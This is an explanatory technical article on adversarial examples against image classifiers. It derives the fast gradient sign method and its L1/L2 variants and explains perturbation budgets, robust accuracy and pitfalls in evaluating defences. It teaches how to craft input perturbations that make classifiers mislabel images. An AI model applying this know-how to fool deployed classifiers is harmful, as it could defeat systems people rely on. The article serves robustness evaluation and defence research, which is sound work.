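# The fast gradient sign attack, perturbation budgets, and the use of L1, L2 and L-infinity distance to compare defences

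## Adversarial inputs, defences and how robustness is scored

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "cat" or "7". The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. A defence is any change to the classifier, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to keep the labels correct despite such alterations. Researchers compare defences by attacking them and counting how many labels are still correct, so the result depends on how large an alteration they allow and how they measure its size.

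The term "adversarial example" dates from 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, showed that a search could find barely perceptible perturbations that change a network's label for an image. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% of the digits correctly labelled. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs much less computation. It moves every input value up or down by a fixed amount ε, following the sign of the loss gradient.

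### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. These values can be written as a list x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), and researchers often rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. Three collections of labelled images appear often in this literature.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size | Values per image (n) |
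|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes in the usual version | 224 × 224, colour, after resizing | 150,528 |

The ImageNet figure is a convention, because the photographs come in many sizes and code resizes them before passing them to a model. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM*, for example, resizes to 224 by 224 pixels. Some ImageNet models take other resolutions, which changes n.

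A classifier turns the n numbers into one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score as its label. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how poorly the scores match the correct label y, where θ is the model's internal parameters. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.30.

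A training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts θ to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and compute how the loss changes with each input value. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of n slopes. For example, if an image had only three values and its gradient were (2, −5, 0), raising the first value by 0.01 would raise the loss by roughly 0.02, lowering the second by 0.01 would raise it by roughly 0.05, and a small change to the third would have almost no effect. These slopes hold only near the original image, so predictions from them get worse as the change grows.

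### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

The perturbation, δ = x′ − x, is the difference between the attacked input x′ and the clean input x. Testing a defence against perturbations requires a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also classifies attacks by these attributes, as well as by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle.

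An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label that the attacker chose. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to pass a malicious program as benign and gains little from having a benign program flagged as malicious. Untargeted attacks are easier in theory, but Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice than a single untargeted attack. This is because many untargeted attacks reduce confidence in the right label, whereas targeted attacks increase confidence in a wrong one.

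A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and how the defence works, and can therefore compute the gradient directly. FGSM is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker knows less, and may see only the labels the model returns for queries. Defence evaluations generally assume a white-box attacker, following the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

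In this field, the limit on an attacker's capabilities is usually a budget ε, the largest perturbation the attack may use. Some limit is necessary because an attacker free to change everything could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be correct to label it a dog. The altered image must also remain valid, with every value still between 0 and 1. Real attackers are not restricted in this way, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They still argue for using it because it is precise enough to test, and because a defence that fails against small bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

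### Three ways to measure a perturbation

A budget means nothing until someone fixes how to measure size. The three common measures are norms, functions that turn the list δ = (δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ) into one non-negative number:

- L1 distance: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|, the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean distance.
- L-infinity distance: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|), the largest change to any single value.

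If an attack changes a clean input from (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.90), the perturbation is (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its L1 distance is 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.07, its L2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its L-infinity distance is 0.04. A budget of 0.05 would therefore allow this perturbation under L2 and L-infinity but not under L1.

### Two definitions of robustness

Carlini and colleagues give two standard definitions. One fixes the budget and asks how bad things can get within it:

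E [ max L(θ, x′, y), over all x′ within distance ε of x ]

Here E stands for the average over inputs and their labels. The other definition fixes the outcome and asks how little it takes to get there:

E [ min distance(x, x′), over all x′ that the classifier gets wrong ]

Some papers report the median of these smallest distances instead of the average. The two definitions correspond to two kinds of attack. FGSM and its multi-step successor, projected gradient descent (PGD), are designed to raise the loss within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues used this kind in their original search, minimising the L2 distance needed to make the network output a label they had chosen.

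A classifier withstands every perturbation of an input up to size ε exactly when the smallest misclassifying distance for that input is greater than ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence to calculate the accuracy at any budget from a list of these distances.

The two definitions can still rank classifiers differently when each is reduced to a single number. For example, on five test images, one classifier's smallest misclassifying distances might be 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, where 0 marks an image it already gets wrong. Another's might be 0, 0.035, 0.035, 0.035 and 0.035. The first classifier has the larger average distance, 0.032 against 0.028, but at a budget of 0.03 it withstands attack on only two images, while the second withstands attack on four.

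### Adversarial training

The fixed-budget definition also gives a recipe for building a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those with L-infinity distance at most ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on the current model with a perturbation from S, and the outer minimum is the defender's choice of parameters θ that makes this worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the images using the current model, computes the loss on the attacked versions, and adjusts θ to lower that loss.

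If the inner maximum were computed exactly and the resulting loss were small enough, no allowed perturbation of the training images could fool the model. Real attacks only approximate that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better, but they acknowledged that an isolated, far more damaging perturbation could still exist. Their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

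Other defences compress or denoise the image before classification, add randomness, combine several models, or come with a mathematical proof of robustness. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* and found that the adversarially trained models were the most robust.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under attack at a given budget. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly without an attack. An input that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts against robust accuracy, because a perturbation of zero is always within the budget.

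Attack success rate measures the same experiment from the attacker's side, but papers calculate it differently. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues report the fraction of correctly classified clean inputs that the attack turns into errors. For targeted attacks, they divide by all inputs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples throughout, so its attack success rate is 100% minus robust accuracy. Invented figures for two models show how much the choice of denominator matters.

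| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct without attack | 800 | 950 |
| Still correct under attack | 600 | 665 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 66.5% |
| Success rate among images correct beforehand | 25% | 30% |
| Success rate over all images, earlier errors included | 40% | 33.5% |

The attack turns 200 of Model A's 800 correct answers into errors, a success rate of 25%. If the 200 images that Model A had already misclassified also count as successes, the rate becomes 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, with no change in the attack or the model.

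The order of the two models also reverses. Model B has the higher robust accuracy, but Model A has the lower attack success rate among images classified correctly beforehand, because Model B starts with much higher clean accuracy and loses a larger share of it. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses the success rate on the ground that robust accuracy reflects a model's initial performance as much as its resistance to attack. Robust accuracy is the more direct measure for a user who cares how many answers are correct under attack. A success rate is close to useless for comparison if its author does not state which inputs it covers.

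### Why a measured score is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. Nobody can try every perturbation of an image with thousands of values, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard (computationally intractable in general) even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run an attack to search for perturbations that cause errors.

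An attack proves that a model is not robust on an input if it finds a perturbation within the budget that causes a misclassification, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because it may have missed a harmful perturbation. Measured robust accuracy can therefore include vulnerable inputs, which makes it an upper bound on the true value.

If an image counts as broken when any attack breaks it, adding more attacks can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it. Suppose a model mislabels 150 of 1,000 clean images. One attack breaks 250 of the remaining 850, for a robust accuracy of 60%, and another breaks 240, for 61%. If 180 images appear in both groups, the two attacks together break 310, and robust accuracy is 54%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) gives this as one reason for combining diverse attacks in AutoAttack,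 a fixed set of four.

Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack to score the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The leaderboard also lists the lowest value anyone has reported for each model. For the top model in their paper's CIFAR-10 table, the AutoAttack value was 66.58% and the lowest reported value was 66.56%, so the additional attack found almost nothing new. The correction can be far larger for a defence that was originally tested badly. Carlini and colleagues say that if a paper claimed 99% and later work reduced this to 80%, anyone comparing against that defence should use 80%.

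The same bias affects the other definition of robustness. As Scionis and colleagues note, the distance that a minimum-norm attack returns is an upper bound on the smallest distance that causes an error, because the search may have missed a closer one. Certified methods give lower bounds by proving that no perturbation up to some size can change the label. According to Croce and colleagues, these bounds often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for models not trained with certification in mind, and RobustBench leaves them out.

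## How the fast gradient sign attack works

FGSM approximately solves the fixed-budget problem when the budget limits the L-infinity distance. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with a linear approximation, for which the best perturbation has a simple formula.

### Deriving the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). For a small perturbation,

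L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker only needs to maximise the sum that follows it, with every |δᵢ| at most ε. An L-infinity budget gives each input value its own allowance, and using one allowance takes nothing away from the others. The attacker can therefore choose each δᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term gᵢδᵢ equals ε|gᵢ|. Putting the choices together gives the attack:

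x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

The attack requires little computation because each image needs only one forward pass through the network, to get the loss, and one backward pass, to get the gradient (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

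### The dual norm, and the steps for L2 and L1

The L1 norm appears in the gain when the budget is an L-infinity budget because the two norms are each other's duals. The dual of a norm is the largest value that g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ can reach when δ has size at most 1 in that norm. With a budget of ε the largest value is ε times as great, so the predicted gain of the best attack is always the budget multiplied by the dual norm of the gradient. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state this rule for Lp norms. An attack with an Lp budget gains ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L2 is its own dual.

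Under an L2 budget, the sum equals ‖g‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂ × cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. It is largest when the angle is zero, so the best step points straight along the gradient:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂

Under an L1 budget, all the input values draw on one shared allowance. Each unit of change to value i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the value with the largest |gᵢ|:

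δₖ = ε · sign(gₖ) for that value k, and 0 elsewhere, with a gain of ε · max|gᵢ|

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes that if several values tie for the largest slope, the attacker can split the budget among them in any proportion without weakening the attack.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived all three steps from one formula:

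δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1))

For p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the step follows the gradient. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent shrinks to 0, so every non-zero entry, however small, gets the full ε. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and every entry except the largest vanishes.

The gain formula also gives a rough estimate of how large a perturbation an image can withstand. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, divide the rise in loss needed for misclassification by the dual norm of the gradient. Suppose a ten-class model has a loss of 0.11 on an image and a gradient with an L1 norm of 50. Misclassification is certain once the loss passes ln 10, about 2.30, because the correct class then has a probability below one in ten and some other class must score higher.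 The estimated L-infinity distance to misclassification is therefore at most (2.30 − 0.11) / 50, or about 0.044. Images with larger gradients are easier to attack, to the extent that the linear approximation holds.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has four values, the gradient is (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and ε is 0.1. The gradient's L1 norm is 5, its L2 norm is √10.5 ≈ 3.24 and its largest entry is 3. FGSM moves every value by 0.1, so the perturbation has an L2 length of 0.2 and an L1 length of 0.4. The table compares it with an L2 step of the same L2 length, an L1 step of the same L1 length, and the gradient scaled down so that the largest change is 0.1.

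| Step | Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| L2 step | (0.185, −0.062, 0.031, −0.031) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.65 |
| L1 step | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Gradient divided by its largest entry | (0.1, −0.033, 0.017, −0.017) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The L1 step gains more than twice as much as FGSM, but it changes one value by 0.4, four times what the L-infinity budget allows. If the attacker cuts that change to 0.1, the gain drops to 0.3. No perturbation with an L-infinity distance of 0.1 or less has a predicted gain above FGSM's 0.5.

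The result also depends on giving both steps the same L2 length. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.1, the same number as FGSM's ε, gains only 0.32. The difference in length grows with image size, because the FGSM step has an L2 length of ε√n when it changes all n values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 step of length ε is about 55 times shorter than the FGSM step.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested the last step in the table on ImageNet, alongside FGSM and the L2 step. They called it "fast grad. L∞", a name that is easy to misread because FGSM is the method that uses the full L-infinity budget. The variant leaves most of that budget unused wherever the gradient is small.

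The steps differ more when the magnitudes of the gradient's components vary more. For a gradient of (1, −1, 1, −1), whose components all have the same magnitude, FGSM, the matched L2 step and the scaled gradient all give the same perturbation.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples, provided the input has many values. Researchers had previously suspected that the cause was extreme nonlinearity in deep networks.

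The argument behind the attack starts with a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the weights have average absolute value m, the increase is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.05, the sum increases by 0.39 for an MNIST image of 784 values and by about 75 for an ImageNet image of 150,528.

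Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because about half of its changes push the sum up and half push it down. If every weight has size m, noise that adds or subtracts ε at random typically moves the sum by about εm√n. In the MNIST case that is 0.014, and the attack moves the sum 28 times as far. In the ImageNet case the attack moves it 388 times as far as the noise does.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the 2014 argument's assumption that the average weight, m, stays constant as the input grows. Standard practice starts a network with smaller weights when each unit has more inputs, so m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The effect of the attack still grows with input size, but in proportion to √n instead of n. Between MNIST and ImageNet, it grows by a factor of about 14, instead of the 192 given by the original argument. They proved the √n growth for most current feedforward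 architectures before training begins. In their experiments, it persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, and weakened under stronger regularisation (penalties during training that keep the gradients small).

### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear explanation by using FGSM on several kinds of model. A softmax classifier computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities. In a maxout neural network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a confident answer only for inputs close to a stored reference point, which makes it much less linear.

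| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

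The two budgets are on different scales. MNIST pixels lay between 0 and 1, while preprocessing had left the CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. A change of 0.25 is large on the MNIST scale, but Goodfellow and colleagues justified it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits.

These figures are for undefended models from 2014. A crude linear attack was enough to break ordinary networks, as the linear explanation predicts. The RBF result also supports this explanation, since the least linear model made fewer errors and had almost no confidence in them. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks because the model's average confidence was only 60.6% on clean images.

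The paper also reports an early adversarial training result, in which a maxout network trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images had an error rate of 17.9% under the attack, down from 89.4%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on images with random noise of up to ε per pixel. These networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM. Noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection, which fits the argument that the direction of the perturbation matters more than its size. But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so it does not show how the network would fare against a stronger attack.

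For logistic regression, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation within the limit ε, rather than an approximation. The model separates two classes with a single weighted sum, and its loss rises whenever that sum moves towards the wrong class, so the perturbation that moves the sum furthest in that direction also raises the loss most. On a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

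### The targeted form and the choice of label

To push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t instead of the correct label and moves against the gradient:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The minus sign is there because a lower loss for t means a higher probability for t. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, since lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other by the same amount. The steps generally differ when there are more classes.

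The targeted form is useful on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, observed that an untargeted attack may only make a network confuse one breed of sled dog with another. They proposed a multi-step attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which leads to mistakes such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used single-step attacks that target either the least likely class or a random one.

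Kurakin and colleagues also found a problem with using the correct label in the untargeted form. An ImageNet network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 87.0% of images under an FGSM attack with ε = 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The direction of the perturbation probably depends on the correct label in a simple way, and the network learned to infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when they trained and tested with the least-likely-class step, where accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% under attack. They recommend against measuring robustness with any one-step attack that uses the correct label, and suggest using the label the model predicts instead.

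### Clipping and zero gradients

Adding ε to a pixel that is already nearly white would take it outside the valid range. The usual remedy is to clip the result:

x′ᵢ = min(1, max(0, xᵢ + ε · sign(gᵢ)))

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) includes this clipping to the valid range as part of the attack. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes clipping as an optional setting in the CleverHans software library. Two people can therefore run FGSM from the same library with the same ε and give the classifier different images. The report's formula for FGSM also leaves out the sign function. Implementing it as written would move each pixel in proportion to its slope, with no fixed limit on the change. In the four-value example, the first value would then move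 by 0.3 instead of 0.1.

Clipping reduces both the size of the perturbation and the gain. If the first value in that example starts at 0.98, it can rise by only 0.02, and the predicted gain falls from 0.5 to 0.26 even if the other three values can take their full steps. The effect is large on MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 1, and clipping completely removes a step that would take a pixel at either limit outside the valid range. The clipped FGSM step is still the best answer to the linear problem, since each value moves as far as its budget and the valid range allow. Clipped L1 and L2 steps are not, because clipping leaves part of a shared budget unused, which the attacker could have used to change other values.

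FGSM leaves a pixel value unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero. If the whole gradient is zero, the attack returns the original image. This can happen when a model is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The image then counts as having withstood the attack, although a harmful perturbation may exist well within the budget. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

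Any nonzero gradient entry moves its pixel by the full ε, so a slope of 0.000001 moves a pixel as far as a slope of 3. When an entry is close to zero, a tiny change in the model can flip its sign and shift the perturbed pixel by 2ε. *ZeroGrad* (2021) links this instability to failures in FGSM adversarial training and suggests leaving out entries whose sign changes from one random starting point to another.

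### Where the linear approximation breaks

FGSM measures the slope once, at the original image, and assumes that it stays the same throughout the budget. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − 12.5δ². The slope at the start is 1, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 predicts a gain of 0.1. But the loss peaks at δ = 0.04, where the gain is only 0.02, and the full step to δ = 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.025.

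According to a lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), FGSM falls short of the best possible attack by a term of order ε². The gap therefore shrinks faster than the budget, but the lemma gives no guarantee at any particular ε. The size of the term depends on how sharply the loss curves and on the length of the step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain that among perturbations with the same L-infinity distance, those with a smaller L2 length tend to have a smaller approximation error. FGSM's perturbation has the largest L2 length its budget permits. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, no pixel value changes by more than about 0.03, but the L2 length before clipping is about 1.74.

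The evidence on how well the approximation works is mixed. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, predictions based on the gradient alone closely matched the measured vulnerability of their networks, including those trained with PGD, the multi-step attack. However, Kurakin and colleagues report in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that the error rate under FGSM on ImageNet stayed between 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32 on the scale of 0 to 255, even though the linear gain should have risen sixteenfold.

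The one-step attack that targets the least likely class became less effective when the budget doubled. It cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 78.4% to 27.2% at ε = 8, but only to 29.5% at ε = 16. Any perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16, so the best possible attack could not have done worse with the larger budget. The step must have overshot on some images. Accuracy under FGSM approaches zero at about ε = 128, but Kurakin and colleagues note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that people cannot recognise the images at that point either.

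Adversarial training with FGSM can make the linear approximation fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM perturbations of 8/255. For the first 22 or so passes through the training data, PGD raised the loss at most 5% higher than FGSM did, so the linear step was nearly as good as PGD's more careful search. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing only with FGSM would have made the network appear far more robust than before.

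To see what had changed, they compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply at the collapse, so the attacker could no longer infer much about the rest of the allowed region from the slope at the original image. When they stopped training before any collapse, shortening the training step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 36.35% to 45.35%.

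FGSM also does not look for the smallest perturbation that works, a limitation that would remain even if the loss were perfectly linear. It moves every value with a non-zero slope by the full ε, even if a tenth of that would have changed the label. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find minimal perturbations. Their own slower attacks search for the smallest distance, and on ImageNet these attacks could make a network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

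## The budget epsilon: units, standard values and limits

A budget such as ε = 0.5 has a fixed meaning only when the norm, pixel scale and dataset are known. For pixel values between 0 and 1, 0.5 is the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10, but an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker erase any image. On a scale of 0 to 255, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is half a brightness level, which is too fine for an 8-bit image file to record. The dataset matters because some images tolerate larger changes than others. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise with an L-infinity size of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable.

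### Converting between pixel scales

An 8-bit image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values between 0 and 1. Many classifiers then standardise their inputs, which means subtracting the channel's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The mean cancels out of the perturbation, but the division does not:

(x + δ − μ)/σ − (x − μ)/σ = δ/σ

A change of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore becomes about 0.125 if the channel's standard deviation is 0.25.

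| Pixel scale | Valid range | One brightness level | Eight levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0 to 255 | 1 | 8 |
| Unit | 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 0.031 |
| Centred | −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.063 |
| Standardised, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 | −2 to 2 | 0.0157 | 0.125 |

L1 and L2 budgets convert by the same factors. An L2 budget of 0.5 on the unit scale is 127.5 on the 8-bit scale and 2 after standardising with σ = 0.25. If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, an L-infinity budget becomes three, one per channel, and L1 and L2 budgets have no single converted value. An evaluator can avoid this problem by making standardisation the first layer of the model and attacking pixels on the unit scale.

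Some models standardise each image by its own mean and standard deviation, as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. They stated their budget as 8 on the 8-bit scale, which is the same for every image. A budget of 0.125 in standardised units would vary with contrast, allowing about 3 levels of change in an image with σ = 0.1 (on a 0–1 pixel scale) and nearly 10 in one with σ = 0.3.

Unit mistakes change the strength of an attack by the same factors. Suppose an evaluator means to use 8/255 but applies 0.031 to inputs standardised with σ = 0.25. The attack moves each pixel by two levels instead of eight, so it is four times too weak and the defence looks better than it is. Applying the standardised budget, 0.125, to pixels on the unit scale allows 32 levels, which is four times too strong. Larger mistakes are easier to notice. A budget of 0.031 on the 8-bit scale is 255 times too weak and barely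 changes the image, while a budget of 8 on the unit scale places no limit on the attack. An error by a factor of four is more likely to be published because the resulting accuracy still looks plausible.

The clipping range must also match the scale. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives it as 0 to 255 for 8-bit images. In the standardised example, it is −2 to 2. Clipping those inputs to between 0 and 1 would limit every pixel to the original brightness range of 0.5 to 0.75, which would damage the image even if ε were zero.

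Papers often give a budget or step size without stating its scale. Carlini and colleagues discuss attacks with a budget of 8/255 and "a step size of 1" in the same sentence. The step is presumably one level on the 8-bit scale, since on the unit scale it would be 32 times the budget. The best-known example in the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, an attack on the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, uses ε = 0.007. They explain that this equals one level of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. A reader who assumed the unit scale would take it for almost two levels.

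The preprocessing makes their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 harder to convert. If the preprocessing had only rescaled the pixels from a standard deviation of 0.25 to the reported 0.5, the budget would be 0.05 on the unit scale, or about 13 levels. If it also mixed the values of different pixels, no single conversion exists.

### The usual budgets and where they came from

Scionis and colleagues list the reference budgets for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The MNIST value in the table is the one Mądry and colleagues used.

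| Dataset | Norm | Budget, unit scale | Budget, 8-bit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 12 | 3,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 127.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet | L1 | 40 | 10,200 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 3.0 | 765 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 | 4 |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.3 | 76.5 |

The first argument for a particular budget size was based on the precision of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that 8-bit images discard all information below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. This supports a budget of up to about one level (1/255), but the usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight levels (8/255).

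MNIST can have a budget almost ten times that of CIFAR-10 probably mainly because its pixels are nearly binary, which is the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave for their ε = 0.25. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can rise to at most 0.3 and a white pixel can fall to no less than 0.7, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would undo the attack on any pixel that started at either extreme. Photographs have no such gap between dark and light values. High robust accuracy on MNIST is therefore less impressive than the size of the budget suggests.

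In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 pixel levels (8/255) on CIFAR-10. They wrote that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity between images, but they did not justify either number in the main text. The CIFAR-10 value soon became a convention. In 2018, Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* described a maximum of 8/255 on that dataset with the words "as is often done". In 2020, Croce and colleagues adopted thresholds from the literature for RobustBench, which they took to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged.

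Croce and colleagues chose an L-infinity budget for ImageNet partly for convenience, because models take images at different resolutions. They treat resolution as a design choice, like architecture, and use 4/255 for every model. They can do so because an L-infinity budget applies to each value separately, although they acknowledge that the attacker's search space is not fully comparable across models. A fixed L2 budget would make the comparison less fair, because doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of values, which halves the change to each value when the attacker spreads the budget evenly.

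Researchers who justify the budget by human perception have used two different standards. Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM's ε as small enough to be undetectable, while Croce and colleagues require only that the true label stay the same. The MNIST budget fails the first, stricter standard, since a change of 76 levels is easy to see. Papernot and colleagues note that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a person to notice.

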